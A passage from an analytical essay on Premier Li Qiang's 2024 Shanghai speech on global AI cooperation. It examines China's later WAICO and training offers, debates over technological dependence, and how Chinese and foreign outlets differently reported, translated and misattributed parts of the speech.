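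Xi's offers in July 2026 were the most concrete so far. Over five years, China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It would also set up AI application centres with six groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system. The training amounts to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of about 130 developing countries, which could make a difference to a small ministry but not to a national workforce. None of the offers includes computing power, which is the most expensive remedy in Li's speech and the hardest for China to supply because it is short of advanced chips itself.

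### How much came from the speech

Much of the policy that seems to have resulted from the speech was older. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 had already raised the idea of an international AI body, and China's UN resolution on capacity building also came before the speech. Li had used similar language before too, asking in his published Davos address for "an open, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for science and technology.

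UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi's list of China's steps also starts with that initiative and leaves out Li's speech. The dates are better evidence than either of these, since a guest would naturally credit his host and Chinese officials conventionally trace policy to the top leader.

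The best evidence that the speech had some influence is its three-part formula, which reappeared almost unchanged in WAICO's goals a year later. But officials probably drafted both from the same policy, and the shared wording doesn't show that the speech led to WAICO's creation. Li stated the programme publicly at the premier's level and summarised it neatly. China would probably have gone ahead with the capacity-building plan, and quite possibly with WAICO, if he had never given the speech.

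### Help or dependence

Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's collection, sees WAICO as a way of moving the Global South onto China's AI "stack", the chips, cloud services, models and software that work together. This could happen without pressure from China. Officials might learn on Chinese tools, and a health ministry might then build its records system around a Chinese model because it was cheap. After a few years, switching would mean rewriting software and retraining staff. The low prices and training that Li recommended could start this process.

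Open models reduce the danger somewhat, because a country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides. It would still depend on others for newer versions and chips.

Johanna Costigan, writing in the same collection, argues that China's offers probably matter more in countries without frontier AI laboratories, which is most of the world. Their governments usually have to choose between foreign suppliers, and may reasonably prefer a cheap one that offers training. KrASIA quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thinks China can present itself as a steadier partner than the United States because of doubts over US export controls on Claude, the AI models of the American company Anthropic.

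Ng and Chan describe another offer, Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement for AI supply chains that India and the Philippines have joined. It is probably less useful to a country that produces nothing the chip industry needs. Although China repeatedly promises to respect other cultures, Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on local data.

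Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful, and she wanted a broader range of countries to join before she believed in this one. More countries later signed up to WAICO, but none of them is a major Western economy. For current members, the dependence argument will be much weaker if the 5,000 trainees come home able to build and adapt AI systems themselves, but stronger if their courses teach them to operate Chinese products. Xi did not specify in his announcement which kind of training they will get.

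## How Chinese and foreign media reported the speech

Foreign reporters published their accounts before the Chinese government published one in English. Pakistan's Business Recorder had posted a story from the French news agency AFP by 14:43 Shanghai time on 4 July, and MLex, a news service that covers regulation, followed at 16:34. Xinhua's English report went up on the Chinese government's website at 19:08. Global Times' *Premier Li calls for global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2024), which draws on Xinhua's report, appeared at 19:41, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a fuller summary at 22:50. The foreign reporters were therefore probably writing from what they had heard, perhaps through an interpreter, while Chinese outlets waited for an approved text.

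The table compares seven reports. Because the sample is small and entirely in English, it can't show how Chinese or foreign media as a whole covered the speech.

| Outlet | Headline | Li's words | Context added | Who commented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | "Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development" | Paraphrase only | The Shanghai Declaration | Nobody |
| Cao, China Daily | "China urges consensus on global AI governance" | Paraphrase only | The UN resolution | The chief executive of Synopsys |
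| Global Times | "event shows China's power, openness in global AI development" (second half) | Paraphrase from Xinhua | Chinese robots and models; foreign exhibitors | Four named or partly named people, all favourable |
| AFP | "Chinese premier calls for international AI cooperation" | "No country can be an exception" | Rivalry with Washington, chip licences, patents | Nobody |
| Anadolu Agency | "No country is safe from AI's risks" | "No country can stay out of it" | The size of China's AI industry, patents | A Chinese deputy minister |
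| Semafor | "China tries to keep up with AI curve" | The sea-voyage comparison | Competition with the US, China's economy | Trivium China |
| Asia Business Daily | "AI is Humanity's Common Asset" (first half) | "No country can avoid this" | Two UN resolutions | Nobody |

### Xinhua's text and its reuse

Chinese editors normally use Xinhua's wording when reporting top leaders' public remarks, since misquoting a premier is a serious mistake and the agency's version has official approval. China Daily's website published Xinhua's report ten minutes after the government's website did. CGTN ran it under the same headline, and Dahe, a news site in Henan province, and iChongqing, a regional site in the south-west, did the same the next day. ANKASAM, a Turkish think tank, also republished it. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC* (Gong, 2024), published in the state newspaper Science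 and Technology Daily as late as 13 July, opened with Xinhua's first sentence, barely changed.

An English search for the speech turns up many Chinese versions of the same Xinhua report, which gave more space to China's record than to Li's three suggestions.

Cao's news story in China Daily covered more of the speech's substance, including cooperation on basic research, talent exchanges, secure supply chains and the non-discriminatory environment. It left out data flows, free trade in equipment, the cheap AI services and the proposed international mechanism. The only outside source, Sassine Ghazi of Synopsys, talked about balancing the pace of innovation with responsibility but didn't comment on Li's proposals.

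### Global Times and People's Daily

Global Times is a nationalist newspaper that belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main paper. It relied on Xinhua for its account of the speech and used the rest of its article to support its headline's claim of power and openness. Its evidence of power was Chinese technology on show, such as Qinglong, a humanoid robot 185 centimetres tall, and new language models from companies including SenseTime and iFlytek. It cited the presence of Tesla and Microsoft as exhibitors as evidence of openness.

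The article cites unnamed "industry insiders and experts" as saying that Li's remarks showed China's role as a great power. Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, praised Li's "deep understanding and vision". Seizo Onoe, who directs standards work at the International Telecommunication Union, said that international cooperation was key to spreading AI's benefits equally and that he looked forward to sharing information at the event. His quotation reads like an endorsement next to Wang's praise, though he doesn't mention Li or China in it. A technology executive in Beijing called China a pioneer, and a visitor was optimistic about Chinese AI.

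None of the people quoted criticises China's policies or asks how Li's proposals would work. The presence of foreign exhibitors is some evidence of openness, though China can more easily let a foreign company show a robot than let it sell an AI service. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, noted in its story on the speech that China restricts access to several American AI products.

The People's Daily (2024) commentary of 9 July never mentions Li. It describes the conference as a step in carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which fits the habit of crediting policy to the top leader. It also attacks "small yard, high fence" and "exclusive blocs" without naming the United States, raising the dispute that the first Chinese reports had left out.

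According to the commentary, the unanimous UN vote of 1 July proved that such policies were against the trend of the times. But the United States had co-sponsored the resolution without giving up its controls, so the vote didn't prove this. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role", Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post article *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*.

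### Rivalry and development in the foreign reports

AFP's first sentence set Li's call for cooperation against the "rivalry between Beijing and Washington". The first three of its nine short paragraphs were mostly about that rivalry, and the other six were mainly about the speech. AFP quoted Li's request for free trade in equipment, which Xinhua's report omitted, so AFP's readers learned of both the request and the dispute behind it.

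AFP explained the dispute less well. It wrote that the US and other countries were alarmed by Chinese technology that they said could be used for spying, and it presented the revoked chip licences as a result. But the US case for limiting chip sales is a separate complaint, mostly about what China could do with American technology.

*China calls for international AI cooperation* (2024), from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, reused AFP's story almost unchanged, but moved Li's remarks on openness above the paragraphs on patents and chip licences and put "No country can be an exception" under the headline. These changes make the story seem to be mainly about cooperation.

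Other foreign outlets focused on poorer countries. MLex's headline was about "more inclusive development", and its report opened with Li's concern that many developing countries had yet to benefit from AI. Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, also emphasised the gap between countries and didn't mention Washington. Like AFP, it cited the UN finding that China files the most generative AI patents, but only as background on China's industry, along with a deputy minister's figure of more than 4,500 Chinese AI companies.

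Anadolu credited the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, for at least part of its account. South Korea's Asia Business Daily probably used the same source, because its report has many of the same lines, including the number of people offline and the remark about everyone developing together. The two reports therefore shouldn't count as independent sources. Searches didn't find the South China Morning Post's original report, or any report of the speech by Reuters or Bloomberg, though all three probably covered it.

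Asia Business Daily used the UN resolution as its main background, presenting Li's speech as part of a diplomatic effort already under way. Its English text describes the Chinese resolution adopted days before the speech, but mistakenly gives it the date and sponsor of the American one from March.

### One sentence in three translations

The three "no country" quotations in the table are probably translations of the same sentence rather than three separate remarks. All three have the same structure and come straight after a remark about the risks of AI. None of the published summaries includes the Chinese sentence, but an expression such as 置身事外 ("to stay outside the matter") would explain Anadolu's wording and, if translated more freely, the other two.

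The translations have different implications, however. "No country can be an exception" suggests a rule that binds everybody, and AFP strengthened this impression by going straight on to Li's call for global regulation. An American reader could take it as a warning to the United States not to exempt itself. "No country can avoid this" refers to a danger that will reach every country whatever its government does.

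Anadolu's "No country can stay out of it" is ambiguous. Pakistan's Express Tribune, which carried the Anadolu story, emphasized danger in its headline, "No country is safe from AI's risks", although no report quotes Li as saying that. The English quotations are translations, so the word "exception" is weak evidence of what Li intended.

### Lines missing from the official summary

Xinhua's English report and the ministry's summary both omit the "no country" sentence, Li's appeal for "more open mindsets", his description of AI as "common wealth", the figure of 2.5 billion people offline and his comparison of AI development to a sea voyage.

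Semafor, an American news site, quotes Li as saying that developing AI is "like setting sail on a vast ocean", with exciting scenery ahead and storms on the way. CoinGeek quotes the same two sentences and a third, which says that those who hold the right course, "work together, and help each other" will reach a better place. CoinGeek is a careless source. For example, it misreported the 2.5 billion people who are offline as nearly half of humanity without access to AI. But the third sentence is plausible, because the other two match Semafor's and it suits a speech about cooperation.

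Semafor introduced the quotation by saying that China was still working out how to use AI to help its economy, which makes the storms sound like China's own troubles. With the extra sentence included, Li seems to be talking about countries making the voyage together.

The people who write official summaries want policy statements that ministries can cite later, so a metaphor about the sea is of no use to them. News agencies want a short quotation that sounds like somebody speaking. Censorship is a poor explanation for the omissions, because the omitted lines are harmless and mostly flattering to China.

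China Daily's English editorial of 5 July is further evidence that officials did not censor the speech. It printed "more open mindsets", the same English wording as AFP, which it either copied from AFP or took from the same interpreter. It also used "common wealth". The Chinese version replaced both phrases with the official wording of the three suggestions. Its editors may not have had Li's original words, and translating the English back into Chinese would have risked misquoting him. Officials could still have cut something sensitive that no reporter quoted.

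### Remarks from other speakers and places

The same English editorial says Li warned that a fragmented approach to AI "is not going to benefit anybody". According to Razdan, Fu Cong said this in New York after the UN vote. Asia Business Daily quotes Li as saying that the resolution reflected China's "responsible attitude", and CoinGeek attributes a longer version of the remark to him. According to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), published two days before Li spoke, Fu made this remark too. Perhaps earlier stories reported the two men's remarks together, and writers who shortened those stories attributed Fu's words to Li.

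Semafor misreported where Li made his remarks on AI in manufacturing. Its item on his call for cooperation said that he wanted manufacturers to embrace AI more openly, and quoted the research firm Trivium China on what might follow if Xi agreed. But Trivium China's *Premier Li touts new “AI + manufacturing” formula* (2024) is about a visit to Jiangsu province on 3 July, when Li toured an industrial robot maker and a chatbot company and told officials to promote "AI + Manufacturing". Porylo's *Deeply Integrate AI With Real Economy* also places his remarks on AI and industry in Jiangsu.

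Semafor didn't say where Li made the remark, so most readers would assume it was at the conference. Trivium, the only independent research firm quoted in the seven reports, was commenting on the Jiangsu visit. It had suggested watching the Shanghai speech for clues about support for AI in manufacturing, but the official summary doesn't mention manufacturing.

### What the two framings left out

The first Chinese reports made it hard to see why Li was asking for some of these things. Cao reported that he wanted secure supply chains and a non-discriminatory environment, but did not mention that the United States was restricting China's access to chips. Without that context, China appears only to be offering help, when it also wanted something for itself. The reports were still accurate in emphasizing developing countries, which take up much of the second suggestion.

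Semafor gave more space to competition and China's economy than to Li's proposals, which it reduced to cooperation and an open environment. AFP covered the proposals better but didn't mention developing countries, so its readers could easily have thought the speech was addressed mainly to Washington.

Chinese and foreign coverage did not differ consistently, even in this sample. Anadolu and Asia Business Daily left out the chip dispute, as the first Chinese reports did, while People's Daily mentioned it five days later. None of the seven reports quotes an official from a poorer country on whether Li's proposals would be useful there.
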